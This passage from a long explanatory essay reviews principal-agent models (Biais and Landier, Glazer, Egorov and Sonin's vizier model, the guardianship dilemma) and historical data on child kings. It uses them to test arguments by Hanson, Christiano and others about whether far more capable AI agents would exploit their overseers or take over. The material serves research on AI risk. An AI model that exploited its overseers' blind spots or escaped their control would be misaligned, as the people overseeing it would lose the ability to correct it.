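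An investor hires a fund manager whose technique has complexity b, between 0 and 1. More complex techniques can earn more, but they have more layers to check, so the manager saves himself more trouble by skipping the checks. Skipping them is worth b × Δ × R to him, where R is the return on the investment and Δ is the probability that the investment fails as a result. If it fails, he loses his wage, w. He does the work only if his expected loss of wages, Δ × w, is at least as large as what he gains by skipping the checks. The Δ cancels, so w must be at least b × R. The manager's share of a period's return is therefore b, the complexity of his technique.

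Competition may not protect investors from managers who use needlessly complex techniques, because young managers have an advantage over old ones. A young manager will be around for two periods, so the investor can motivate him in both with a single payment at the end, which he loses if he neglects his work in either. An old manager will soon retire, so the investor cannot defer her pay in this way. A young manager can therefore choose a somewhat more complex technique than the previous generation and still cost the investor no more than hiring older managers one after another. When he grows old, the next generation can likewise choose a somewhat more complex technique than his.

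Biais and Landier give a simple case in which returns rise with complexity up to some level and then stay flat. Suppose an investor has 100 and can earn 100 by herself in each of two periods, and everyone values money in the later period at half as much as money now. Investing by herself is then worth 150. A manager with b = 0.1 earns 150 per period, worth 225 in total, and more complexity would not raise the return.

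| Generation of managers | Complexity | Manager receives | Investor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 15 | 210 |
| Next | 0.2 | 30 | 195 |
| Next | 0.4 | 60 | 165 |
| Next | 0.5 | 75 | 150 |

Complexity stops rising at 0.5 because beyond that the investor would be better off without a manager. At 0.5, the managers take the whole gain from delegation. The investor is 60 worse off than she was with the simpler managers, even though she is rational and can see how complex each manager's technique is before hiring him.

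The result depends on investors paying a small cost to look for another manager, which stops managers of the same age from competing with one another. If looking is free, competition can keep complexity at 0.1, though other outcomes are possible too. The managers in the table choose specialties that are hard to supervise, but they don't become more intelligent in general. The model therefore matters for Hanson's question only if greater intelligence gives agents more such specialties to choose from. That seems likely enough, but Biais and Landier don't try to show it.

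They also compared American industries between 2010 and 2016, measuring complexity by the number of functions an executive has and by how often the word "complexity" occurs in companies' annual filings. Average pay grew more in the industries where complexity grew more. They say this does not establish cause. Both measures could also reflect larger or more demanding jobs, so the result is weak evidence that executives collected rents.

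### Staff who also compete for the owner's money

*Allies as Rivals* (Glazer, 1999) models a firm in which the skills that win outside business can also help employees win things from the firm itself, such as a bigger budget, a promotion or a share of the assets. A manager may therefore prefer to hire people of low quality, even though better staff bring in more from outside.

In a made-up example, an owner has assets of 1,000. An ordinary manager wins her 50 in outside business and diverts 2% of the assets to himself, which leaves her 30 ahead. A brilliant manager wins 90 but diverts 8%, which leaves her only 10 ahead, so she hires the ordinary one. If she had assets of 200, the ordinary manager would leave her 46 ahead and the brilliant one 74, so she would hire the brilliant one. In the version published in 2002, Glazer found more generally that employers hire better staff when the firm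 has fewer assets.

He also found that they hire better staff when outside competition is stiffer. Suppose the owner has her 1,000 again but her rivals have improved, so the ordinary manager now wins only 10 and the brilliant one 85. The ordinary manager would leave her 10 poorer and the brilliant one 5 richer, so she switches to the brilliant one, even though he takes four times as much from her. She now makes 5 instead of the 30 she made before her rivals improved.

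Glazer's model comes closer than the others to the ordinary suspicion of clever subordinates, and its owner knows what she is getting. But the argument depends on the same people having both skills. An engineer who is brilliant at designing turbines may be bad at office politics, and an owner who could hire for one skill without the other would have no reason to avoid talent.

### Experts hired to beat other experts

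Hanson also wanted a model in which two competitors both lose when the agents available to them become more capable. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012), published seven years earlier, describes something close to this. In its model, firms that trade securities can invest in expertise, which helps them judge what a security is worth. A firm with expertise gets better terms because the other side is more reluctant to try to take advantage of it. But competitors invest too and cancel out the benefit, so firms spend more on expertise than is good for them.

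*Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) adds a labor market in which firms compete to hire experts. Some are bankers, who help create gains that a firm can share with its trading partners, and others are traders, who help it take a larger share of the gains. Firms bid for traders partly to defend themselves, and traders earn more than bankers.

Two firms might split gains of 100 equally. A trader can shift 20 to his employer from the other firm. His employer would then have 70 before paying him and the other firm would have 30, so each firm would pay up to 40 to keep him from working for the other. If they bid against each other, his pay rises to 40, and both firms end up with 30. A better trader, who could shift 30, would earn 60 and leave each firm with 20. A more skilled trader therefore leaves both firms worse off, even though he works faithfully for his employer.

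Christiano relies on the same kind of rivalry when he answers Hanson's example of the child monarch by supposing that the king next door gets much smarter advisers. But he also expected the child to lose influence to his own advisers on matters the child no longer understood. Everyone in the model understands what is going on, including why the trading firms lose money to their experts, so the model supports only the part of Christiano's claim about rivalry.

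Rivalry makes ability harmful when people use it to take things from each other. If the expert in the example could instead add 20 to the 100 that the two firms share, at least one firm would gain from his arrival unless he kept the whole 20.

Glode and colleagues find that expertise does further harm when prices become more volatile. A firm then has more reason to fear that an expert on the other side of a trade knows something it does not, so trade breaks down and the gains from it are lost. Expertise therefore creates a tail risk, since experts who do little harm in most years can stop the market from working when volatility rises sharply.

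### Pay that follows an incomplete measure

A principal often cannot observe what she wants, so she pays for something she can count. Christiano's slower scenario concerns this problem, and an example with a single hospital can easily reproduce it.

Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses, with 20 in the emergency department and 80 on the wards, and its board pays the manager more when emergency waiting times are shorter. Let the hospital's value to its patients be the number of nurses in emergency multiplied by the number on the wards, so that neither group is any use without the other. The starting value is 20 × 80, or 1,600. A manager of average ability moves 30 nurses to emergency before the doctors stop him, and the value rises to 50 × 50, or 2,500. A brilliant manager overcomes all resistance and moves all 80 ward nurses, which makes waiting times the shortest in the country but reduces the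 value to 100 × 0, or zero.

Both managers want the same thing and are judged by the same measure. A manager's skill at pursuing it helps patients at first, while the emergency department is short of nurses, but harms them later. A board that looked only at the average manager's results would conclude that the bonus worked well and that a more capable manager would do even better.

The harm can go below zero if some of the agent's options destroy what the principal already has. Take the owner of a factory who pays her manager according to reported revenue. He can choose among three ways of working:

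- Honest work produces measured revenue of 10 and is worth 10 to her.
- Padding, in which he ships goods to dealers who will later send them back, measures 12 and is worth 6.
- Stripping assets, in which he sells the machines and books the money as revenue, measures 20 and is worth −50.

The manager's pay rises with the measure, and he cares only about his pay, so he picks the method that scores highest among those he has thought of. A dull manager thinks only of honest work, a smarter one also thinks of padding, and a still smarter one thinks of all three methods. The owner's return, before the manager's pay, depends on both which methods he has discovered and which ones she has ruled out.

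| The manager has thought of | She forbids nothing | She forbids asset stripping | She forbids both tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Honest work and padding | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| All three | −50 | 6 | 10 |

In the column where the owner forbids nothing, she is worse off with each increase in the manager's intelligence, and at the highest level she is far worse off than if she had hired nobody. In the column where she forbids both tricks, his intelligence makes no difference to her. A smarter manager therefore harms her only if he finds tricks that she hasn't thought of or can't enforce a ban on.

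She can guard against padding and stripping without thinking of every way he might do them. If she pays nothing extra for revenue above 10, he gains nothing from either, but he also has no reason to produce 15 by honest work. She might also suspect that he has some disastrous option without knowing what it is. If she thinks there is a probability p that he will find one worth −50, and expects honest work otherwise, she gets 10 − 60p on average and should hire him only if p is below one in six.

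Competition can make her accept much worse odds. If her competitors have all hired such managers and she will lose 20 by not hiring one, she is better off hiring him as long as p is below one half. Carlier and Davidson expected economic models to confirm that principals under enough competitive pressure would take risks like this, even if doing so harmed everyone else.

The example also assumes that intelligence improves the manager's tricks more than his honest work. If the smartest manager could produce 25 honestly, he would not sell the machines, because that would score only 20 on the owner's measure. The owner would get 25 from him, more than from any of the others. So a longer list of tricks makes a smarter agent worse for the owner only when cheating scores higher on the owner's measure than the agent's best honest work.

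### Do these models assume their conclusion?

Carlier and Davidson doubted that economists could learn much about disasters from models of unawareness. The economists they spoke to thought the conclusions followed almost immediately from the assumptions. The disagreement is about whether a principal will overlook a catastrophic action, and anyone writing a model has to assume an answer to that. They must also list the actions a far more intelligent agent might take, and nobody knows what those are.

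The factory example is open to this criticism because both the figure of −50 and the owner's failure to anticipate it are arbitrary assumptions. If the figure were 5, the result would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

Hanson replied that a model should be judged by whether it is useful, and that many useful models have conclusions that follow directly from their assumptions. Supply and demand is one, and nobody rejects it for being simple.

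He was right that simplicity is not a defect, but the unawareness models are harder to test than supply and demand. An economist can check separately whether a frost has killed part of the orange crop, and then see whether the price of oranges rises. The equivalent first step for the unawareness models would be to check how many disastrous actions a principal has failed to imagine, which nobody can do in advance. Researchers can count such surprises afterwards, across many principals, but the models don't help them do it.

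The objection also fits some of these models much better than others. Francetich and Schipper derived the high-cost contractor's silence about the possibility of low costs from what each contractor stands to gain, rather than assuming it. Biais and Landier did not assume that investors would lose the whole benefit of hiring managers, and removing the cost of searching changes that outcome. These results can surprise people who accept the assumptions, and they suggest looking for trouble where agents choose their own methods and where principals rely on the agent to tell them what is possible.

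But these models do not contain the very large losses that Hanson asked about. Biais and Landier's investors can always walk away with 150, and the ministry in the radar example never loses by hiring a better contractor. Only the factory owner ends up far below where she started, and her loss comes from a blind spot written into the model as an assumption.

Carlier and Davidson conceded to Hanson that the most extreme AI scenarios involve unawareness on a different scale from anything in ordinary human dealings. They agreed that this was a reason for doubt, since departures from past patterns are usually unlikely, but thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence. To support their view, a model would have to make the principal's blind spots grow with the capability gap, but Zhao's model and Francetich and Schipper's fix them at the start.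 How fast blind spots grow with the gap in ability between real people, and how often agents exploit them, are empirical questions.

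## Do rulers have more to fear from able ministers?

The salesmen and contractors in most economic models can waste a principal's money, but the principal can still reward or punish them afterward. A ruler's minister can help someone else take the throne, and the old ruler then can't do either. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this danger in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, even a ruler who reasons perfectly can do worse with an abler minister, so it bears directly on Robin Hanson's example of a child monarch choosing ministers.

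### A vizier who can tell when a plot will succeed

A dictator faces an enemy who may be strong or weak. A strong enemy will overthrow him unless he takes expensive precautions, such as doubling the palace guard, while a weak enemy will fail even without them. The dictator cannot tell which kind he faces, so he employs a vizier to judge. The vizier always recognizes a strong enemy but sometimes mistakes a weak one for strong. His competence, θ, is the probability that he recognizes a weak enemy as weak.

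When the vizier believes the enemy is strong, he can either warn the dictator or accept the enemy's bribe and keep quiet. If he gives the warning, the dictator takes precautions, survives and pays him a wage, w. If he keeps quiet and the enemy really is strong, the dictator falls and the vizier collects the bribe. If he keeps quiet but was mistaken about the enemy, the dictator survives, discovers the treachery and pays him nothing.

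Suppose the wage is 10 and half of all enemies are strong. Out of 100 enemies, a vizier with θ = 0.2 spots all 50 strong ones but also mistakes 40 of the 50 weak ones for strong. When he thinks an enemy is strong, he is right in only 50 of 90 cases, or 56% of the time, so he would need a bribe of more than 18 to give up a guaranteed wage of 10. A vizier with θ = 0.9 mistakes only 5 weak enemies for strong, so he is right 91% of the time and will change sides for anything above 11.

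In general, the vizier stays loyal unless the bribe exceeds

L = w + (1 − θ)((1 − q)/q)w,

where q is the chance that the enemy is strong. The first w replaces the wage he gives up, and the rest compensates him for the risk of backing a loser. That risk shrinks as his judgment improves. A vizier who never made a mistake would need only slightly more than his wage.

If the enemy's means are equally likely to be any amount up to 40, the vizier with θ = 0.2 stays loyal 45% of the time and the one with θ = 0.9 only 27.5% of the time. The abler vizier is easier to bribe because he knows when treachery is safe, not because he is greedier or likes the dictator less.

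### How much competence the dictator wants

A vizier who thinks every enemy is strong would be completely loyal, but the dictator would learn nothing from him. To see how the dictator weighs loyalty against good advice, suppose that only a quarter of enemies are strong, precautions cost him 20 and losing power costs him 100. The wage is still 10, and the enemy's means still run up to 40. Without a vizier, the dictator would do best to take precautions every time, at a cost of 20. The table gives his average costs with different viziers, excluding wages.

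| Vizier's competence (θ) | Bribe needed | Chance he is loyal | Cost of precautions | Cost of overthrow | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 77.5% | 12.0 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 62.5% | 7.8 | 9.4 | 17.2 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 32.5% | 2.1 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

The vizier with θ = 0.9 rarely causes a false alarm, but a dictator who employs him falls 17% of the time. The dictator does best with the mediocre vizier in the third row. A vizier with perfect judgment would cost the dictator 20 again, so the dictator would gain nothing by employing him.

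A loyal vizier would have reduced the cost to 12.5 if θ = 0.5 and to 6.5 if θ = 0.9. The agency loss is therefore 4.7 with the mediocre vizier and 12.5 with the able one, or 62.5% and 92.5% of what a loyal vizier of the same ability would have saved the dictator. The dictator is also worse off overall with the abler vizier, and disaster is almost twice as likely. But as in the standard models, he is never worse off than he would be with no vizier.

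He wants less competence in three circumstances:

- The enemy is richer. If the enemy could never pay more than 20, the dictator would choose a vizier with θ = 0.67, whom nobody could afford to bribe. When the enemy may have up to 40, he settles for 0.5.
- The enemy is more likely to be strong. The dictator would choose 0.625 if a fifth of enemies were strong, compared with 0.5 when a quarter are. A vizier who suspects a strong enemy is then more likely to be right, so he is cheaper to bribe.
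- Precautions are cheaper. If they cost 15 instead of 20, false alarms matter less, and the best choice falls to about 0.22.

A ruler with rich and powerful enemies has the strongest reason to employ a minister who cannot judge them well, even though such a ruler might seem to need good advice the most.

In 2019, Hanson asked for a model in which relative intelligence causes large agency problems. An earlier model by Egorov and Sonin goes part of the way. Their dictator understands his situation as well as the vizier does and lacks only one fact, so the harm comes from the vizier's better information, not better reasoning. The harm also requires an enemy who wants to bribe the vizier. If the enemy had no money, the dictator would want the vizier with the best judgment he could find.

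### Why harsher punishment does not solve the problem

A dictator can punish a traitor as well as withhold his wage, but punishment deters able viziers less. A traitor suffers it only if the plot fails, and an able vizier rarely joins a plot that fails. Suppose that, in the original example where half of all enemies are strong, the dictator adds a punishment as bad as losing 30. The bribe needed to turn the vizier with θ = 0.2 then rises from 18 to 42, more than the enemy can ever pay. The bribe rises only from 11 to 14 for the vizier with θ = 0.9, and it does not rise at all for one who never makes a mistake.

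A dictator's promises and threats expire when he falls, which ordinary contract models leave out. If a shop owner promises her salesman a bonus, by contrast, a court will make her or her heirs pay it, whatever he has done to her business in the meantime. Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson that economists mostly study agents whom somebody else can punish, and the vizier model shows how much can change when nobody can. Higher pay works better than punishment, since doubling the wage doubles the bribe any vizier needs, but the dictator has to pay the higher wage in quiet years too.

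Egorov and Sonin are less careful about the enemy's promises. Once the enemy is in power, he has no obvious reason to pay a vizier who has just shown how readily he betrays his master. An able vizier should foresee this, which might keep him loyal. He would be easier to tempt if he had friends or relatives on the other side, or if the enemy paid in advance.

One of the two authors, writing in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), called the model a "toy model" and compared it with the simple pictures of the atom used in high schools. He thought such models give a rough idea of how something works but are often useless for precise forecasts. The figures above are rough too, because different assumptions about the enemy's wealth would change all of them.

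*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) extends the idea to a ruler's whole career. A ruler who represses his opponents makes a challenge less likely but also makes losing power more dangerous. Whoever overthrows him will expect him to be just as harsh if he returns, and so has more reason to repress him first. With more to lose, the ruler chooses less competent but more loyal advisers. In the example in the table, raising the ruler's loss from being overthrown from 100 to 130 lowers the best level of competence from 0.5 to 0.25. The ruler then makes worse decisions, even though he had good reasons for choosing each adviser.

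They use this to explain why dictators with councils and professional staffs still make disastrous decisions, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. They expect many rulers to begin with brilliant people around them and end with mediocre ones. They admit some rulers do the opposite, including Francisco Franco, whose technocrats reformed the Spanish economy in 1957–59, about two decades after he took power.

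### Other reasons why able subordinates might be less loyal

The vizier is dangerous because he is good at judging plots. Many able ministers have other talents, and a brilliant finance minister may be hopeless at intrigue. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models subordinates whose competence lies in other tasks, such as running the economy. The subordinate also decides how loyal to be, which determines how likely the dictator is to survive. If the dictator falls, his successor may hire the subordinate.

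Zakharov found that less competent subordinates are more loyal. Suppose two ministers each earn 10, but under a new ruler the able one could expect to earn 8 and the dull one only 1. The able minister would lose 2 if the current ruler fell and the dull one would lose 9, so the dull one has much more reason to defend the ruler. This is true even if the able minister takes no bribe and doesn't want a change of ruler.

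In Zakharov's model, dictators who care more about economic performance hire abler subordinates and lose power sooner. Hiring an able minister can still be the better choice for a ruler, because he may prefer ten prosperous years to twenty poor ones. Dictators who give more weight to the future hire incompetent subordinates more often, since they have more to gain from a long reign.

Armies pose a similar problem, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. On the usual account, a ruler keeps his army weak to avoid a coup, unless a serious threat from outside his regime forces him to accept a competent army and the risk that comes with it.

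Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this account misses the main danger. Besides staging a coup, an army can betray a ruler by standing aside when a crowd or a rebel force tries to overthrow him. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, since the new rulers need soldiers too, so it has little reason to fight for the old ones. This is Zakharov's argument about outside options applied to a whole institution. Paine concludes that rulers will prefer a competent army only when the rebels are so radical that they threaten everyone in the regime, including officers, since the army will not otherwise fight for its ruler.

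McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, are more optimistic about strong armies. Officers who overthrow the government must then defeat the enemy it was facing, so a coup becomes less attractive as that enemy gets stronger. A serious external threat can therefore make an army more loyal. The vizier, by contrast, becomes cheaper to bribe when the enemy is more likely to be strong. He can sell his master to the enemy, whereas the officers would have to fight it. Whether a dangerous enemy makes an able agent more or less loyal thus depends on whether the agent and the enemy can make a deal.

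In these models an agent can change masters or remove one. Spencer Pantoja, Scott Gehlbach and Zhaotian Luo have been working on a model in which he can also become the master. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (2025), they point out that economists who study firms take for granted who is the principal and who is the agent. In a dictatorship the right-hand man may try to take the ruler's place, and if he succeeds, he needs a right-hand man of his own.

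Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes three kinds of relationship that follow from the model and names each after a historical figure. A ruler with little ability recruits no regular deputy, because he would have to give away too much to prevent a coup. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, had no regular deputy and often served as his own defense minister. Rulers in general recruit people who are neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. The ablest rulers can safely recruit very able deputies. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach thinks such partnerships are rare, because they also depend on the right deputy being available.

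A made-up example shows why the ruler's own ability matters. Suppose power is worth 100 and a talented deputy would bring in another 60. Against an inept ruler, a coup by the deputy would succeed 75% of the time, so the ruler must share about 75 with him to deter it. This leaves the ruler 15 worse off than if he ruled alone. Against an able ruler, the coup would succeed half the time, so sharing 50 is enough, and the ruler gains 10. If power were worth 200, even the able ruler would have to share 100 and would do better without a deputy. Gehlbach and his coauthors likewise find that rulers are more likely to govern alone when holding power is very lucrative.

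The deputy is equally talented in each case, so the difference comes from the capability gap. The other models in this section vary the agent's ability but mostly leave out the ruler's. If Gehlbach and his coauthors are right, an able minister is a danger mainly to a ruler who could not beat him in a struggle for power, and Hanson's twelve-year-old monarch is an extreme example. Their result does not directly apply to a ruler who can rely on others to defend his throne. Gehlbach chose the historical figures to illustrate the results, so these examples do not test them.

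### Whom rulers have appointed

Egorov and Sonin cited historical examples in support of their 2011 model but called the evidence anecdotal. One example is the limited schooling of officers in the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, which fits the idea that he preferred loyal men to able ones. But schooling is a rough guide to a secret policeman's skill. A party that recruited from workers and peasants would have had many officers with little schooling even if Stalin had not feared able subordinates.

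A 2020 study of Argentina's dictatorship by Scharpf and Gläßel compares officers within one army. The least capable joined the secret police, partly because they had poor career prospects elsewhere, and this tied them to the regime. Their motive closely resembles the one in Zakharov's model. It explains why weak officers were loyal, but it does not show that abler officers would have betrayed the regime in the same jobs.

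The most detailed figures on appointments come from China. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) covers the careers of more than 1,200 Chinese army officers and over 10,000 appointments. It uses having worked with a top party leader earlier as a proxy for an officer's loyalty, and having fought in a war as a proxy for competence.

The leaders promoted more officers with personal ties to them around the party splits and mass protests of 1987 and 1989, and again around the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012. The share of generals on the party's Central Committee with such ties rose from 21% to 39%. The share with combat experience rose from 6% to 23% after military incidents around Taiwan raised tensions with the United States in the late 1990s, and the leaders put less weight on personal ties. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced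 the main results from Mattingly's data. A mistake in the calculations is therefore unlikely, but the reproduction cannot show whether personal ties and combat experience are good measures of loyalty and competence.

Personal ties are a more convincing measure of loyalty than combat experience is of competence. Officers who had fought Vietnam as young men in 1979 were reaching the top ranks around the turn of the century, so their age could explain part of the rise in combat experience. An officer with a powerful patron may also be very good at his job. Mattingly found that Chinese leaders usually try to promote officers who are both loyal and competent, and favor one quality over the other only under pressure. The results support a trade-off between loyalty and competence at the margin, but they do not show that leaders feared competence itself. A leader who expects a challenge may want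 friends in senior posts even if able strangers are no more dangerous than less able ones.

Egorov and Sonin cite Mattingly's work and three other studies as confirming the trade-off. All four are about China, where one party has controlled the army since before it came to power, so they are weak evidence about monarchies or about military regimes with frequent coups.

Rulers who put loyalty first seem to fare worse in war. Officers need to know and trust one another and be able to move troops quickly, both to stage a coup and to fight well. A ruler who prevents coups by splitting up his forces or promoting friends can therefore expect a weaker army. Talmadge argued in a 2015 book that such coup-proofing undermines the battlefield performance of authoritarian armies, and RAND (2025), an American research institute, likewise reports that armies tend to fight worse the more they concentrate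 on preventing coups. In earlier work on Egypt, Brooks found that the army fought better after political conflict at home had eased.

These findings suggest that rulers give up military effectiveness to feel safe. A general who simply overrated his friends as officers would also appoint too many of them, but he would have no reason to split up his own army. Other causes could still explain part of the link between coup-proofing and defeat. For example, poor and divided countries tend to have both more coups and worse armies.

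Recent military purges in China fit a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, counted 43 generals and admirals listed as purged since July 2023 in a report to the US Congress. It found that 29 had been senior operational commanders. The purge removed some of Xi Jinping's most experienced officers. But operational commanders also control the most troops, so Xi might have feared that power more than their talent. The count also leaves out how many senior commanders kept their jobs.

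In *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014) studied how long cabinet ministers have lasted in sub-Saharan Africa since independence. They found that a minister's risk of dismissal rises at first, then falls once he is entrenched. They argue that leaders' fears for their own survival explain much of why so many governments in the region have lacked competence. The pattern of dismissals is consistent with this argument, but it does not show that the ministers who left were abler than those who stayed.

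Some rulers have avoided the trade-off. Mattingly points to regimes that came to power through revolution or rebellion, which usually have strong armies and few coups. These regimes often place political officers throughout the ranks or share power with their commanders. Reiter argued in 2020 that some methods of preventing coups do not lower the quality of officers. An able agent is much less dangerous when the ruler can watch him or give him a stake in the regime, and the vizier model leaves out both.

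Nearly all of this evidence concerns whom rulers chose, dismissed or kept apart. It shows what rulers believed about able subordinates, and they may have been wrong. Coups ended about 35% of the authoritarian regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2010, so rulers had good reason to fear their officers, but not necessarily the ablest ones. To find out whether the ablest were more dangerous, researchers would have to compare how often able and mediocre subordinates betrayed similar rulers, accounting for the tendency of nervous rulers to appoint able men only if they already trust them. Mattingly's data can't be used for that comparison with coups, because China's military leaders have never attempted a coup to bring down the Communist regime.

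## How often were child rulers overthrown by their guardians?

Child rulers offer a fairly direct way to see how agents treat a much less capable principal. A nine-year-old king rarely picks his own ministers and can't match any of them in ability, so the capability gap is about as wide as it gets between people. If a wide gap is dangerous in itself, guardians should have overthrown child rulers more often than ministers and relatives overthrew adult ones.

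That comparison tests only the gap. Robin Hanson suspects in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that a child monarch does better with smarter agents, and testing that would also require knowing how able each guardian was.

### The rulers Armstrong named

Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with three examples, two of which fit his argument. Edward V became king of England in April 1483, when he was twelve. His uncle Richard, Duke of Gloucester, took charge of him as Protector, claimed that the boy's parents were not validly married, and took the throne as Richard III eleven weeks after Edward's reign began. Edward and his younger brother disappeared in the Tower of London, and historians generally presume they were murdered. Athitayawong was ten when he became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, in 1629. His chief administrator, who had already got rid of the boy's elder brother, removed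 him after 36 days and made himself king.

The Guangxu Emperor of China came to the throne in 1875 at the age of three, and his aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, governed for him until she formally handed over power in 1889. She confined him to his palace in 1898, when he was 27 and had just tried to push through a rapid series of reforms. A regent who already rules may have little to gain from deposing a child, so the conflict comes when the child grows up and wants the power.

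Other guardians stayed loyal to the child they served. Henry III of England was nine when he was crowned in October 1216, and *Ruling Children* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) mentions that someone had to find child-sized robes for him. Rebel barons and a French prince held London and much of the south-east. The leading nobles chose William Marshal, a famous soldier of about seventy, as guardian of the king and the kingdom. Marshal defeated the French and the rebels at Lincoln in 1217, and Henry's position as king was secure when Marshal died two years later.

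Louis XIV inherited the French throne at four. His mother was regent, and her chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, brought the monarchy through five years of revolts. Louis kept his crown, but Mazarin took a very large agency rent, amassing one of the largest private fortunes in France.

### Every English king who inherited as a minor

Anyone could lengthen either list, so an estimate of the risk needs a complete set of cases, chosen without regard to how they ended. Six kings of England since 1066 came to the throne as minors and had others govern for them. (Henry VIII was two months short of eighteen, but he had no guardian.)

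| King | Age at accession | Who governed for him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry III | 9, in 1216 | William Marshal, then other ministers | Reigned until he died in 1272 |
| Edward III | 14, in 1327 | His mother Isabella and Roger Mortimer | Seized power at 17 and reigned until 1377 |
| Richard II | 10, in 1377 | Councils of nobles and officials | Lost the throne to a cousin in 1399, at 32 |
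| Henry VI | 8 months, in 1422 | A council that included his uncles | Lost the throne to Edward IV in 1461, at 39 |
| Edward V | 12, in 1483 | His uncle Richard | Lost the throne to Richard after 11 weeks |
| Edward VI | 9, in 1547 | The Duke of Somerset, then the Duke of Northumberland | Died of illness in 1553, at 15 |

Of the six child rulers, only Edward V lost his throne while still a minor. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from under 1% to 64%. The cases also aren't fully independent, since all six come from one country, and Henry VI and Edward V both lost their thrones during the Wars of the Roses.

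Adult kings of the same period provide a rough comparison. The six boys reigned for about 44 years before their eighteenth birthdays, and one of them, Edward V, was deposed. Between 1066 and 1553, kings over eighteen reigned for about 440 years and lost the throne six times: Edward II, Richard II, Edward IV, Richard III, and Henry VI twice, because he briefly regained it. (This leaves out the months that King Stephen spent as a prisoner in 1141.) The men therefore lost the throne about once every 74 years. The boys' higher rate could be due to chance, because even at the men's yearly risk, there would have been a 45% chance of at least one deposition in 44 years.

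An adult king can also be much less capable than his guardian, so a study that records only kings' ages would miss cases like Henry VI's. In 1453 Henry had a mental collapse that lasted more than a year, and Richard, Duke of York, governed as protector. York gave up the office when the king recovered, but six years later he claimed the throne. After York died in battle, his son took the throne as Edward IV.

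A count of depositions also misses most of what guardians did to their charges. Edward III and Edward VI both count as kings whose guardians did not overthrow them. But Roger Mortimer took lands and titles for himself and had the young Edward III's uncle executed. The king's friends later arrested Mortimer at Nottingham Castle. When Edward VI was dying, Northumberland helped him change the succession in favor of Lady Jane Grey, who had just married Northumberland's son.

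Ability does not distinguish the loyal guardians in this set from the disloyal one. William Marshal, who rescued a boy king, and Richard of Gloucester, who replaced one, both had long records as successful commanders. Richard's closeness to the throne gave him a motive that Marshal lacked, but that does not fully explain the difference. Henry VI's uncle John, Duke of Bedford, was probably the ablest man in the family, and he spent his thirteen years as next in line defending the child's claim to France.

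### Child kings in the rest of Europe

A larger sample would help, but it is unclear which rulers to include. In History Today's *Minor Monarchs*, the historian Emily Joan Ward counts nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium who succeeded before the age of fifteen between 500 and 1500. Ward (2017), in *Child Kingship in England, Scotland, France, and Germany, c.1050 – c.1250*, cites a count of more than eighty for 1000 to 1500 alone, and adds that underage kings were, if anything, more common earlier. The two counts are consistent only if they use different rules. For example, many kings had their sons crowned during their own lifetimes, and a list that includes those boys will be much longer and will contain many who had a living father to protect them.

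Ward's thesis compares boys who became king in the four kingdoms of its title. She examines kidnappings, the exclusion of mothers, rival claimants, and neighbors and nobles who took advantage of a child's weakness, and she disputes that these reigns were necessarily more violent than those that began with an adult king. In her account, violence against boy heirs was fairly common among the Merovingians, who ruled the Franks from the fifth to the eighth century. After King Chlodomer died in 524, his brothers killed two of his young sons to keep them from a share of the kingdom. By the eleventh century such killings had become rarer in many kingdoms, and changes in inheritance meant that boys faced fewer rival claims from adult relatives. The children were no more capable than before, so something other than the gap in ability between child and guardian must explain the improvement.

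The kidnappings also suggest that once everyone accepted that the crown belonged to a particular child, an ambitious man without a claim of his own did better by controlling the child than by removing him. In 1062 the archbishop of Cologne lured the eleven-year-old Henry IV of Germany onto a boat on the Rhine, carried him off and took over the government from his mother. He needed Henry alive and on the throne because he could rule only in the boy's name.

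Some medieval writers thought a child ruler could even be an advantage. Ælred of Rievaulx, a monk who described the accession of twelve-year-old Malcolm IV of Scotland in 1153, wrote that a boy could sometimes rule better by taking advice than he would later by relying on his own power. This is close to Hanson's view of abler agents. But writers had reason to be tactful about reigning families. Vincent of Beauvais went further than Ælred and claimed that the first and best kings were children, but he was addressing the queen of France and her young sons.

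*Killing Kings* (Eisner, 2011) covers a much larger sample of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22% of their deaths were violent, including accidents and deaths in battle. The University of Cambridge summary of the work puts murder at 15% of all deaths, or about ten murders for every thousand years of rule. The killers most often wanted to put someone else on the throne.

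The same summary describes young monarchs as especially liable to violent death, but it gives no rate, and its example is again Edward V and his brother. An able agent could be just as dangerous to an adult ruler, as another of its cases shows. In 969 the wife and chief general of the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II, an experienced general himself, killed him in his bedroom, and the chief general became emperor. Murder counts are also a poor substitute for deposition counts, since they leave out boys whom usurpers sent to monasteries instead of killing.

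### Risk by age at accession

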